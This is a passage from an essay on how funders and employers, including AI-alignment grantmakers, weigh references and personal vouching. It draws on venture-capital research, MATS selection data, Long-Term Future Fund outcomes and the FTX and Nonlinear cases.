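That could simply mean a few universities produce both good founders and good investors. An early draft by Garfinkel and colleagues reported that connected investments outperformed the same investors' unconnected ones, so better investors can't be the whole explanation. But an investor who went to Stanford might do better with Stanford founders because those founders do better with all investors.

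Garfinkel and colleagues also looked at changes in each firm's partners. If a firm funds more founders from a university after hiring a partner who graduated from it, the tie probably affected who got money. But this test alone doesn't show that the tie led to better choices.

A test in their February 2025 draft addressed that question more directly. When investors have more money to spend, they fund some companies they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If investors held fellow alumni to a lower standard, the alumni companies in this borderline group should have done worse than the others, but they did better. The abstract of the August version omits this test and says only that the results "suggest" better deal-making. Other research found that startups funded through new alumni ties failed more often and reached fewer IPOs, so the question remains open.

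The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different relationships. An investor who attended the same university as a founder may know people who can describe how the founder works, while an investor who shares a background with a co-investor may just have a partner who repeats his opinions. Two alignment funders who trained at the same programme and back the same project could have both the advantage and the problem.

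Incentives may matter as well. VCs who favour a weak founder from their old university bear the consequences themselves, as journal editors do when they accept a friend's bad paper. This gives them a reason to use the connection to learn how good the founder is. VCs can also help founders after investing, so a higher IPO rate may reflect that help as much as their choice of founders.

### Pattern matching

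Investors who can't learn much about a new company often ask whether its founders resemble people who succeeded before. This is called *pattern matching*, and it can favour insiders even when nobody makes an introduction.

Suppose 1,000 founders each start a company, and ten of the companies become great successes. Four of those ten founders went to the same engineering school, as did 46 of the other 990. A graduate of that school has an 8 per cent chance of great success (4 in 50), compared with about 0.6 per cent (6 in 950) for anyone else. The school is a useful clue, but an investor who funds only its graduates will miss six of the ten successes. An investor who remembers the four successful graduates and forgets the 46 others will also overrate the next graduate.

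In *Venture Capital (Mis)Allocation in the Age of AI*, Lyonnet and Stern (2022) used machine learning to predict how well new French companies would do, and compared the predictions with VCs' choices. Their data came from administrative records that cover companies with and without VC funding. VCs had funded some companies that did predictably badly and passed over others that did predictably well. They tended to choose founders with traits that were more common among the most successful entrepreneurs than among the rest, as a theory of stereotyped thinking would predict.

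The main weakness is that nobody knows how the unfunded companies would have done with an investor. One company might grow to €5 million alone and €6 million with an investor, and another to €1 million alone and €20 million with an investor. The investor should choose the second, but the first would look better in the records of companies that grew without VC money. Some of the companies that VCs "passed over" may also never have wanted an investor.

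Ramana Nanda (2025), discussing the paper at a workshop, raised further doubts. The French companies looked older or more established than typical startups. About 60 per cent survived to age five, compared with roughly 40 per cent of American startups, and at least 35 per cent had a bank loan, compared with 16 per cent. He also asked how the study handled companies that were bought without ever raising VC funding.

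His most important question was whether the predictions would still work if the model measured success in actual amounts instead of logarithms, which count every tenfold increase equally. Suppose one investor has ten companies worth €2 million each, and another has nine worth €100,000 each and one worth €100 million. The second portfolio is worth five times as much, but its average logarithm is far lower. A model that predicts logarithms would rank the first higher, but VCs are looking for the €100 million company. Nanda has found it much harder to train models to predict such rare, enormous successes.

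The paper's later title, *Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices* (2025), drops the word "misallocation". That seems wise, since the evidence that investors rely on stereotypes is stronger than the evidence of what this costs them.

Bissoto (2024) also compared algorithms with investors. A portfolio chosen by his models would have put 55 per cent more money into successful startups than an average investor of similar size did, and 52 per cent less into failures. He took care to use only information available at the time. But the average investor is easier to beat than the best ones, and counting successes and failures barely distinguishes a huge success from a modest one. Some investors already use such models, and Bissoto suggests this may have made startups' results harder to predict in recent years.

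More recent work tests general-purpose AI models. *Can AI pick better founders than VCs* (TBPN Digest, 2025) describes VCBench, an Oxford benchmark of 9,000 anonymised founder profiles. Critics worry that a model might recognise a famous founder from the details. The benchmark also counts raising over $500 million as a success, so a model's score partly reflects how well it predicts what other investors will like. Manifund had the same problem when it valued Timaeus by its later grants.

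An algorithm that learns from past successes also relies on pattern matching. A researcher interviewed in HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away from Breakthroughs* warns that investors who screen startups with AI may move money away from unusually original companies. An alignment funder that trained a model on its past grants would run the same risk. It would also have fewer examples to learn from than a venture investor, and it could not use profits to correct the model's mistakes.

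### Where the comparison with philanthropy fails

Investors can learn from their returns, but they don't always do so. Only 11 per cent of the firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed analysed their past investments quantitatively. An alignment funder has worse data and would have to decide what counts as success before it could analyse its past grants this way.

Introductions also help VCs compete for deals. The average firm makes 1.7 offers for every deal it closes, and a mutual friend can persuade a founder to take one investor's money over another's, so contacts are valuable even if they tell the investor nothing about the founder. Few alignment funders have to persuade anyone to accept a grant. Alignment employers do compete for good researchers, so hiring is closer to venture capital in this respect than grantmaking is.

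VCs can also correct a bad choice more easily than grantmakers can. They bargain hard for control of the board and sometimes replace the founder. Baker and Gompers (2003) found that only about a third of VC-backed companies still had a founder as chief executive at their IPO. A grantmaker can usually do little more than decline to renew the grant, even when the project is harming other people, so it has more reason to check references before paying.

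For outsiders, the largest difference between venture capital and alignment funding is the number of funders they can ask. Gornall and Strebulaev found 28,000 investors to email, and a founder needs only a few of them to be interested. Only six of the AI safety funders on Manifund's list take general applications. If each funder overlooks strangers as often as each investor does, a far larger share of good alignment projects than of good startups will run out of funders to ask.

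## What MATS's selection records show about references

MATS, the training programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, has records that few funders or employers in the field keep. They show who applied, where the applicants' referees worked, which applicants the mentors wanted and how the mentors later rated the people they got. A May 2026 analysis of these records is the closest public work to a test of references using data from the alignment field.

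MATS relies on trusted people's judgement. Its staff pick advisers, the advisers pick mentors and the mentors pick fellows, which Filan calls a "chain of trust" in *MATS mentor selection*. For the winter 2024–25 programme, 12 advisers rated 87 would-be mentors, and MATS generally took those who averaged at least 7 out of 10. One commenter complained that outsiders couldn't check the chain without knowing who the advisers were. MATS had kept the names private so that advisers would speak frankly, but it later published some.

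Mentors also provide references for participants after the programme. In a survey of MATS alumni, 21 people said a reference from their mentor was one way MATS had helped them, compared with 32 who mentioned better skills.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme as its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. About 2,200 people applied. In Stage 1 they described their background and interests, and an AI model screened out those who clearly fell short. In Stage 2 an AI model scored the rest against a rubric. For the empirical track, research skills made up half the score, technical skills 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent.

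The best-scoring applicants went on to Stage 3, where they applied to *streams*, research groups led by one or more mentors. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. Altogether, the streams ranked 189 people, and MATS made about 120 offers.

Applicants could name two referees, and the streams' reviewers could read their references. For its next programme, MATS contacts referees only for select candidates. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it sends referees a form with its own questions, so they don't have to write a letter.

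### Where the analysis comes from

The figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 short analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and is not on MATS's website. It mentions someone called Sanyu who labels the data, and MATS's staff page lists Sanyu Rajakumar as running the application process. The programme size it gives also matches MATS's announcement. Someone with access to MATS's records therefore probably produced the analyses, but MATS does not appear to have confirmed them publicly, so it would be safer to check with MATS before relying on the figures.

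The text of the analysis also needs checking against its tables, because the two disagree in several places. For example, according to the text, information from applications explains less than 25 per cent of the differences between fellows in mentors' ratings, but the table gives 8, 34 and 26 per cent for three successive cohorts. An AI tool may have done some of the work, since the method notes mention an instruction file of the kind people write for Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

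### Who gets ranked

The page *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants. An AI model sorted their referees by where they worked. This table shows the share of applicants whom at least one stream ranked. It leaves out referees the model couldn't place, and an applicant with two referees can appear in two rows.

| Where a referee works | Applicants with such a referee | Ranked, with such a referee | Ranked, without one |
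|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| University, other science or engineering | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

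An applicant with a referee at an AI safety organisation was nearly three times as likely to get a ranking as one without. Applicants with referees in academic machine learning were also clearly more likely to get one, and those with referees in industry outside AI were clearly less likely. Chance could explain the remaining differences. According to the text, applicants with government referees and those with industry referees were both less likely to get a ranking, but the table shows this only for industry outside AI.

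Part of the 12-point gap for AI safety organisations arises because applicants whom MATS rejects early often never submit references. Largely for this reason, the records show no classified referee for 412 people, and streams ranked only three of them. Without those 412, the gap is still large, at 19.6 per cent against 8.9 per cent.

Of the 189 people whom streams ranked, 140 did not have a referee at an AI safety organisation. Having one may have helped, but it was not necessary to be ranked.

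### How well referees predict a ranking

The analysis measures prediction with the *AUC*, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that, given one random applicant whom a stream ranked and one whom no stream ranked, the predictor gives the ranked applicant the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

Among all 2,203 applicants, 26 per cent of the ranked ones had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 10 per cent of the others. In a random pair, there is a 23.3 per cent chance that only the ranked applicant has such a referee, and a 69.3 per cent chance of a tie, usually because neither has one. The AUC is therefore

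0.233 + 0.693 / 2 ≈ 0.58.

This is low for something that nearly triples an applicant's chances, because most applicants don't have such a referee and the measure doesn't distinguish between those applicants. The strict referee in the theory section, who endorsed few people but was usually right, would score low for the same reason.

Stage 3 is a harder test of references, because MATS has already removed the weakest applicants. Among the 791 empirical applicants who got that far, having a referee at an AI safety organisation had an AUC of 0.57. The types and number of referees together reached 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the Stage 2 score. The 0.63 may be slightly too high, because the analysis doesn't report testing its formula on applicants it wasn't fitted to.

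The analysis calls references "useful but secondary" to the Stage 2 score. That fairly describes the separate figures, but a funder or employer would want to know whether adding references to the score improves the prediction, which the analysis doesn't test. It does test adding other information, including a coding test and a test of research taste, and none of it clearly improved the prediction.

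Being involved in AI safety does not seem to be enough on its own. The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, had an AUC of only 0.52 at Stage 3. Unlike a list of courses, a referee at an AI safety organisation may show that the applicant has done real work with someone there.

A small group of applicants shows how much direct acquaintance with a mentor can matter. Fourteen people who had failed Stage 2 had trained with Neel Nanda, who runs his own selection process alongside MATS's. Streams ranked 57 per cent of them, but ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring empirical applicants who had passed Stage 2 in the normal way. Most of the trainees' rankings came through Nanda's process, so a mentor who had seen them work evidently disagreed with the rubric. The analysis doesn't follow what the trainees did afterwards, so it can't show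 whether he was right.

None of this shows that referees know who is good. Reviewers could read the references, so the figures partly measure how much the references swayed them. The AUC could be the same if every stream preferred applicants whose referees it had heard of. The type of referee may also be a proxy for other advantages that insiders have in hiring, such as knowing which research problems a group takes seriously.

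### How fellows with different referees performed

A better test is how people did in the programme. *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* uses the previous cohort, the only one with records of both referee types and mentors' ratings. Mentors scored fellows on skill in their subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. The table gives the average of the four scores, out of 10, for 86 fellows.

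| Where a referee works | Fellows with such a referee | Rating, with such a referee | Rating, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, other science or engineering | 9 | 7.90 | 7.38 |
| AI safety organisation | 32 | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| University, social science, humanities or policy | 10 | 7.44 | 7.44 |
| Government or policy organisation | 5 | 7.30 | 7.45 |
| AI or machine-learning industry | 21 | 7.19 | 7.52 |
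| University, AI or machine learning | 40 | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| Other industry | 5 | 7.15 | 7.46 |

Fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation scored about a third of a point higher than the rest. Half of that cohort's ratings lay between 6.75 and 8.25, so the difference is modest, corresponding to a validity of roughly 0.15. With only 32 fellows in one group and 54 in the other, the true difference could be from slightly negative to about 0.8 points.

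Fellows with a referee in academic machine learning scored half a point lower than the rest. This fits employers' complaint to MATS about professors who call all their students brilliant. On its own, the difference is just large enough to be unlikely by chance, but comparing seven types of referee makes a chance difference of this size more likely. Among applicants for the next cohort, however, those with this kind of referee were more likely to be ranked.

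MATS's central reviewers had scored these fellows on research independence, publications, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Among the 59 fellows with complete records, those scores explained 18.3 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings. Adding whether the fellow had a referee at an AI safety organisation left the figure at 18.3 per cent.

This zero is weak evidence because the sample has only 59 people. With so few, four scores unrelated to performance would explain about 7 per cent of the differences by luck. The estimate for the referee also has a wide margin of error. Even if the true correlation, after allowing for the review scores, were 0.26, the full validity that Hunter and Hunter reported for reference checks, a sample of this size could still show none.

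In three MATS cohorts, applicants with higher scores on a standard coding test were more likely to get in, with AUCs of 0.70 to 0.78. But *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 between those scores and mentors' ratings of performance. This does not prove that the test was useless, because mentors rated only people who had got in, and range restriction weakens such correlations. It is still a good reason not to treat a ranking as evidence of ability.

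### What the ratings leave open

The records show where each referee worked but not what they wrote, so a researcher at an AI safety organisation who called an applicant careless counts the same as one who called her the best in years. The analysis therefore tests whether it helps to know somebody at such an organisation, not whether that person's opinion is accurate.

Selection can also hide the value of a reference. Suppose a stream gives points for an applicant's research record and for her references, and takes everyone with at least 10. One borderline fellow gets in with 6 points for her record and 4 for her references, and another with 9 and 1. If a point of either kind predicts performance equally well, the two fellows will perform about the same. Comparing their ratings would suggest that references don't matter, although the stream was right to count them.

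The same process could have produced the low ratings for fellows with academic referees. If reviewers gave those referees too much weight, some of the fellows would have got in with weaker records in other respects. Nobody can check this without knowing how the rejected applicants would have done.

The mentors' ratings are an imperfect measure too. Two of the four scores, for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, favour people who already know the field, who are also more likely to have a referee in it. *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that the four scores rise and fall together, and that a single overall score captures 69 per cent of the variation in that cohort's ratings. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's commitment may therefore rate her research more highly as well. Mentors had also chosen many of these fellows, possibly after reading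 their references, and may have seen what they expected.

Other measures of success don't settle the matter. Reviewers' scores for the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme had a correlation of only 0.06 with the mentors' ratings. Publications would be more objective, but only 12 of the cohort's 87 fellows had published anything, and by the analysis's estimate the cohort had had only about six months to do so. The analysis of publications didn't include referee types either.

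MATS could answer the question better than anyone else in the field. Because referees fill in a standard form, MATS could score their answers and compare the scores with fellows' later performance. It could also hide references from a random half of each stream's reviewers and see whether they chose better or worse than the others. The summer 2026 programme ended in August, so MATS should by now have ratings for about 120 more fellows.

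### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is an older record that follows up on the people the fund backed in two early rounds, at least two years after they got the money. In one of those rounds, the managers had chosen grantees through independent votes followed by discussion. Sempere searched the web and two community forums, and sorted 23 grants worth about $804,000 by outcome.

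| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

One clear success was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. His earlier videos had averaged about 20,000 views, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere noted that views matter only if some viewers go on to do something useful, which is much harder to measure.

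People with experience of the kind of work they proposed did noticeably better. That is a reason to judge applicants by what they have already done, though Sempere saw a drawback in people having to work unpaid until they have something to show.

The retrospective doesn't record which grantees the managers already knew, so it can't show whether insiders did better than strangers. The fund published its reasons for many of these grants, and someone could search them for personal ties, but only 17 grants have a known outcome, which is too few to tell much. For example, if seven of eight insiders and four of nine strangers had succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

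Sempere also left out five of the 28 grants in the two rounds because of a perceived conflict of interest. Those five were worth $195,000. Even an outside reviewer working alone, with no say over the money, had ties to some of the people he was supposed to assess.

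## How chains of vouching have failed

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX could not return its customers' deposits, and more than $8 billion was missing. A year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, his FTX Future Fund, which brought regranting to the field, gave over $160 million to effective-altruist causes in less than nine months. Many people trusted him partly because others did. Court records, press reports and later interviews show what some of them had checked themselves and what they had accepted on someone else's word.

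### How Bankman-Fried became an insider

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), met Bankman-Fried, then a student, around 2012. They discussed "earning to give", taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Bankman-Fried then joined a trading firm and did donate. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* notes that he was one of CEA's largest donors before he started a company, and that he worked briefly at CEA and sat on its board.

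In 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of CEA, launched Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm. TIME reports that Luke Ding, a donor, invested $6 million. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main funder, lent the firm cryptocurrency worth $110 million. Sources told TIME that without such donors, Alameda would have needed months to raise anything close to that amount, and would have got worse terms.

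By then several people had seen Bankman-Fried keep a promise to give money away. This was good evidence that he was committed to the cause, but it showed little about how he would handle other people's money.

### The messages to Musk

In March 2022, while Elon Musk was considering buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him to offer an introduction to Bankman-Fried. *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer* (Bove, 2022) describes the messages, which became public through the lawsuit over the purchase. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". MacAskill replied that he was worth about $24 billion and could easily contribute $1–3 billion, and possibly up to $8 billion. Musk then asked, "You vouch for him?" MacAskill answered "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to humanity's long-term future.

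MacAskill told Greenberg (2024), in *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*, that he had met Bankman-Fried alone about half a dozen times, as well as in groups, mainly to discuss charity. In 2021 he asked Bankman-Fried directly whether he still meant to give his fortune away. He hadn't examined the business that the fortune came from, but he was reassured that venture capital firms had invested in it.

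In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), MacAskill explains that he only wanted Bankman-Fried and Musk to talk. Bankman-Fried thought Twitter would be a profitable investment, and MacAskill was in touch with Musk because Musk had pledged to give away at least half his wealth. That is a fair defence of a warm introduction, which commits the person making it to very little, but Musk had also asked MacAskill to vouch for Bankman-Fried. MacAskill could have given a more limited answer, saying that he knew Bankman-Fried as a donor and couldn't speak for his companies.

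A month later Michael Grimes, a senior banker at Morgan Stanley, also recommended Bankman-Fried to Musk, calling him an "ultra genius". Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried actually had $3 billion in cash. The two recommendations got Bankman-Fried a phone call with Musk. Bankman-Fried backed off after the call, according to Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022), and never joined the deal.

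### What former colleagues had said

Four years earlier, in April 2018, Alameda's other managers, who worked with Bankman-Fried every day, had offered to buy him out if he resigned. The document they prepared for the meeting, which TIME saw, accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. Colleagues wrote that they didn't trust him to meet investors alone. He refused to resign, and the four managers left along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

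According to four people who knew of the discussions, Mac Aulay and others warned three leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried: MacAskill; Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund; and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In an email that TIME reviewed, one person wrote that MacAskill had dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* had also reported on the earlier debate soon after FTX went bankrupt.

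MacAskill recalls hearing that Bankman-Fried was reckless, managed people badly and wanted to double down instead of accepting a lower return. TIME's sources say MacAskill also heard about dishonesty and inappropriate relationships with subordinates. He told Greenberg he didn't know about the claims about relationships at the time. He also asked an investor close to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor said there was no need. Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019.

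By 2022 MacAskill had several reasons to discount what he had heard. The investor had kept some money in Alameda. The people who left had expected the firm to fail, but Alameda and FTX both seemed to be thriving. Some of them had since advised the Future Fund, become regrantors for it or put their own savings on FTX. Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment later checked his summary of this and told him it was accurate.

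These three reasons overlap heavily as evidence. One former employee said that Bankman-Fried was "the one with the billions", and that saying anything worse about him would have meant ignoring how wrong the earlier predictions had been. So the critics had changed their minds because of FTX's apparent success, and MacAskill then counted both the success and their change of mind as evidence. A commenter on his post added that people who stayed close to FTX also stayed close to its money, which makes their return even weaker evidence.

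Alameda's success also answered only one of the critics' complaints, their prediction that the company would collapse. It couldn't show that Bankman-Fried reported his numbers honestly, because a company that misreports its numbers can look successful for years.

### What the investors added

MacAskill named Sequoia and BlackRock among the investors whose backing reassured him. Such firms can demand accounts that an outsider like him wouldn't see. But whatever they examined, they didn't find the fraud, and their investment reassured people who had done no checks of their own.

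Another commenter on *Personal reflections on FTX* had worried about FTX for reasons unrelated to the 2018 dispute, including reckless spending and purchases that propped up the price of FTX's own tokens. In November 2021 this person put the risk of customers losing money at 10 per cent a year, but was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud. The commenter lowered the estimate to 5 per cent in March 2022 because FTX had survived a crash in cryptocurrency prices, passed an audit and raised money from Sequoia.

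Trust may also have flowed the other way. FTX's adverts used the language of effective altruism, and one showed Bankman-Fried saying that he was in cryptocurrency to do good. Former colleagues knew about his character and investors had access to the company's figures, but nobody seems to have combined the two. A vouch quickly loses value when it passes through several people (see the theory section). Here it also came back to people who had helped to start it, and they took it for confirmation.

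MacAskill did make one direct enquiry. In September 2022 he learned that FTX was trying to raise money in the Middle East. He thought this was odd, so he asked Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no. Singh later pleaded guilty to fraud, although MacAskill isn't sure how much he knew when he answered. Even an honest engineer would have been a poor person to ask, because his job and wealth depended on FTX.

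### Whether anyone could have known

Defenders point out that professional investors lost money too. A commenter on *A personal statement on FTX* thought it unfair to expect charities to outperform the market with far less information. Michael Lewis, a financial writer who followed Bankman-Fried closely for a book, told people he had seen no warning signs either. Another commenter replied that MacAskill and the Future Fund's staff knew more than the market did about Bankman-Fried's personality and the people around him.

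The warnings of 2018 couldn't have revealed the fraud. Prosecutors date it from 2019, and the people who raised concerns told TIME that they hadn't foreseen anything like it. A former Alameda employee notes in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article* that those who quit before FTX existed had no first-hand knowledge of its dealings with Alameda. This is a good defence against the charge that effective altruists should have detected a crime, but a weaker one against the charge that they should have vouched for Bankman-Fried more cautiously, since that required only mentioning that half his first team had left.

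Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed CEA and about a dozen other projects, commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its links with FTX. MacAskill and Beckstead were both among its trustees. The former federal prosecutor who led the investigation reported that his team had reviewed tens of thousands of documents, interviewed dozens of witnesses, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew about the fraud (Halperin, 2023). At Bankman-Fried's trial, three witnesses who had pleaded guilty testified that only they and Bankman-Fried had known.

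This clears the charity's people of a serious suspicion, but it doesn't settle who heard which warnings or how they responded. Robinson (2024), who ran the charity's American arm, explains in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that the charity won't publish more because witnesses spoke in confidence and the charity would lose legal protections. The investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees. Robinson doubts that a public inquiry would uncover much more, since the people who know the most have the least reason to cooperate. *We need an independent investigation* and other critiques call for one anyway, because the leaders' accounts and the press reports still conflict.

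FTX is poor evidence that formal review would have done better, because venture capital firms do far more checking than most grantmakers and also failed to spot the fraud. It also can't show how often vouching goes wrong, because nobody has counted the people the community vouched for who then behaved well. Newspapers have no reason to write about them.

### Nonlinear and the warning that stayed vague

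In early 2023 two founders of Nonlinear, an organisation that supported new projects on AI risk, asked to visit a shared office in Berkeley. *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023) describes how Pace, the office's manager, handled the request. Kat Woods, one of the founders, had listed referees, and they were positive or very positive. Someone else strongly advised against the visit, having heard that former employees felt exploited over pay. But those employees were afraid to come forward, and the warning was too vague for Pace to picture what had happened.

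Pace let the founders come for a week and told Woods that the report had weighed on him. He thought banning people based on vague, anonymous descriptions would be too easy to abuse. On the first day, a second person told him privately about two employees who had had terrible experiences. He then spent between 100 and 200 hours investigating.

Pace concluded that two employees who had lived and travelled with the founders had been isolated and poorly paid, at about $1,000 a month, and that the founders had threatened to retaliate if the employees left or criticised Nonlinear. He also reports that Woods told him she expected that she and her employees would not say bad things about each other. These are allegations, and Pace warned readers that he had mostly been looking for negative information.

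Nonlinear rejects Pace's account. Spartz, another of its founders, said that it disputed at least 85 of the claims. In December 2023 Woods published a long rebuttal, *Nonlinear's Evidence: Debunking False and Misleading Claims*. LessWrong's *Nonlinear (org)* (2023) lists it beside an outside critique of how Pace investigated. Before Pace published, Woods had told him not to trust one of the two employees, and Nonlinear had shown him messages in which people wrongly believed that this employee had earned $500 or nothing. Pace replied that the employee had given him the correct figure herself and had readily shared her bank records.

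Whoever is right about the details, the warnings reached decision-makers late. Nonlinear received $599,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the first half of 2022, while both employees were working there, and both had left by July. A referee who had met the founders at conferences could have praised them sincerely, but only someone who had worked for them could have described what it was like. If Nonlinear's version is correct, the same secrecy also harmed its founders, because they couldn't answer a complaint that nobody would spell out.

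### Mechanize and different aims

A vouch can also disappoint people without anyone behaving badly. Tamay Besiroglu helped run Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and had received a grant through Manifund's regranting programme. In 2025 he co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Manifund made him a regrantor that year and listed him under the new company's name.

Some people in AI safety objected that donors had supported Epoch to help society prepare for advanced AI, and that its former staff were now using their expertise to speed AI up. Besiroglu answers that automating work would bring enormous abundance, with higher living standards and goods people can't yet imagine. He has stated this aim openly, so his critics disagree with him about what is good for the world rather than accusing him of deceit.

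People who vouched for his ability as a researcher would have been right, but a donor who worries about the pace of AI also needs to know what a grantee wants to do with that ability. MacAskill, by contrast, vouched for Bankman-Fried knowing about his stated goals but much less about his conduct. A formal panel might not have foreseen Mechanize either, because a grant application describes the proposed project and the applicant can do something else afterwards.

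### Why bad news moves poorly

Praising a colleague usually pleases everyone involved, while criticising one carries a personal risk and mostly benefits strangers who will never know about it. One early Alameda employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's influence, and his closeness to MacAskill, discouraged people from speaking out if they hoped to work in effective altruism. Another recalled Bankman-Fried claiming that the movement's leaders would believe him over any critic. Protos' *We read the 230-page investigation into FTX so you don’t have to* reports that the examiner in FTX's bankruptcy alleged that the company had paid off whistleblowers.

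The critic's own standing matters too. Some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics at CEA, according to one of TIME's sources. Her friend Naia Bouscal, who also worked at Alameda, remembered MacAskill taking Bankman-Fried's side in a phone call and said he "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. MacAskill says he doesn't remember making a threat. He says the person concerned agrees that he didn't mean to intimidate her, and he remembers the tense conversation being about something else.

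Legal risk is another reason to keep quiet. A person who makes a damaging factual claim can be sued for defamation, and even a weak suit is expensive to defend against. After FTX collapsed, lawyers repeatedly warned Effective Ventures that public statements were dangerous, and for several months the organization required staff to get approval before saying anything about FTX. Robinson thinks the policy may have prevented lawsuits but made it much harder for the community to work out what had happened.

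Confidentiality makes a warning less useful, because a referee who promises to protect a source has to leave out the dates, places and incidents that would let a listener judge the story. Friendship can also weaken a warning, because people find innocent explanations for those they like. MacAskill told Greenberg that he and Bankman-Fried never spent time together simply as friends, but TIME quotes a 2022 dinner invitation in which MacAskill called Bankman-Fried "my friend".

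Suppose ten people have worked for a founder and three have serious complaints, but each of the three has only a 20 per cent chance of telling a stranger. An evaluator who phones all ten still has a 51 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of hearing no complaint. A clean set of references is therefore much weaker evidence of good conduct than it appears. If the evaluator could persuade the three to speak 70 per cent of the time, the chance of hearing no complaint would drop to about 3 per cent.

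Warnings can also reach people who don't act on them. The commenter who feared for FTX's customers had told someone about all of those concerns, but later found that this person had forgotten most of them. Another reader of MacAskill's post asked whether it had been anyone's job to gather such information.

### A central place for concerns

The community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does part of that job. Three of its members offer to help with personal or community problems in *Contact people for the EA community* (Wise, Low and Darnell). According to CEA's *What does “community health” mean?*, the team can talk to someone who has harmed others, bar that person from CEA's events, and tell other groups and organisations about the problem. *Community Health and Special Projects* explains that the team also advises on decisions that could go badly wrong, and that people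 can contact it anonymously.

The main argument for such a team is that it can connect reports that mean little separately. If three assistants on three projects each complain that the same founder paid them late, the people running each project may dismiss it as a mix-up, but a team that hears all three complaints will see a pattern. It can also warn employers without making every former employee repeat a painful story, and it has more practice than most managers at weighing conflicting accounts.

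The strongest objection is that confidentiality can be unfair to the accused. In *Our team's work on interpersonal harm in the community*, Wise (2022) describes trying to reduce harm while being fair to the accused, and admits that confidentiality makes this difficult. Nonlinear had only two employees who lived with the founders, so almost any detail would have shown who had complained. If the team hides the details, the accused can't offer an alibi or produce a message that would change the team's understanding of what happened. They may then lose a job or grant without learning that a complaint existed.

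The team is also part of CEA, which has its own interests. In 2018 Bankman-Fried sat on CEA's board, so a report about him would have gone to employees of a charity he helped oversee. One commenter on MacAskill's post had approached the team with concerns and found it short of resources. The team's expertise is also limited, and another commenter wouldn't have expected a team that mostly handled personal conflicts to judge whether a company was well run.

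Some of the unfairness is avoidable. The team could tell the accused the substance of a complaint once enough people had made similar ones that the accused couldn't tell who complained first. It could also tell employers whether a warning is based on documents, a first-hand account or hearsay, and whether the accused has had a chance to reply.

### What changed afterwards

Effective Ventures made the best-documented reforms. It matters to alignment because its projects in 2022 included EA Funds, BlueDot Impact and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some of its projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but never paid. Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse* reports that the charity's British and American arms agreed to pay FTX $26.8 million.

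According to Robinson, the charity began checking the background of everyone who gave or seemed likely to give more than $50,000, and became more willing to refuse money because of a donor's character. He still thinks these checks would probably have missed FTX's fraud, which only expert auditors were likely to find. The commercial database that the charity uses relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, so it can't flag someone who hasn't been caught.

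The charity changed how it takes references too. A prospective board member now names one character reference, and the charity separately contacts others who have worked with the candidate. It also consults the community health team, reviews the candidate's social media, and gives the heads of its projects time to object. These steps make it more likely to hear from people the candidate would not have chosen. Board members must also declare conflicts of interest whenever they vote, and staff can send concerns to the board anonymously.

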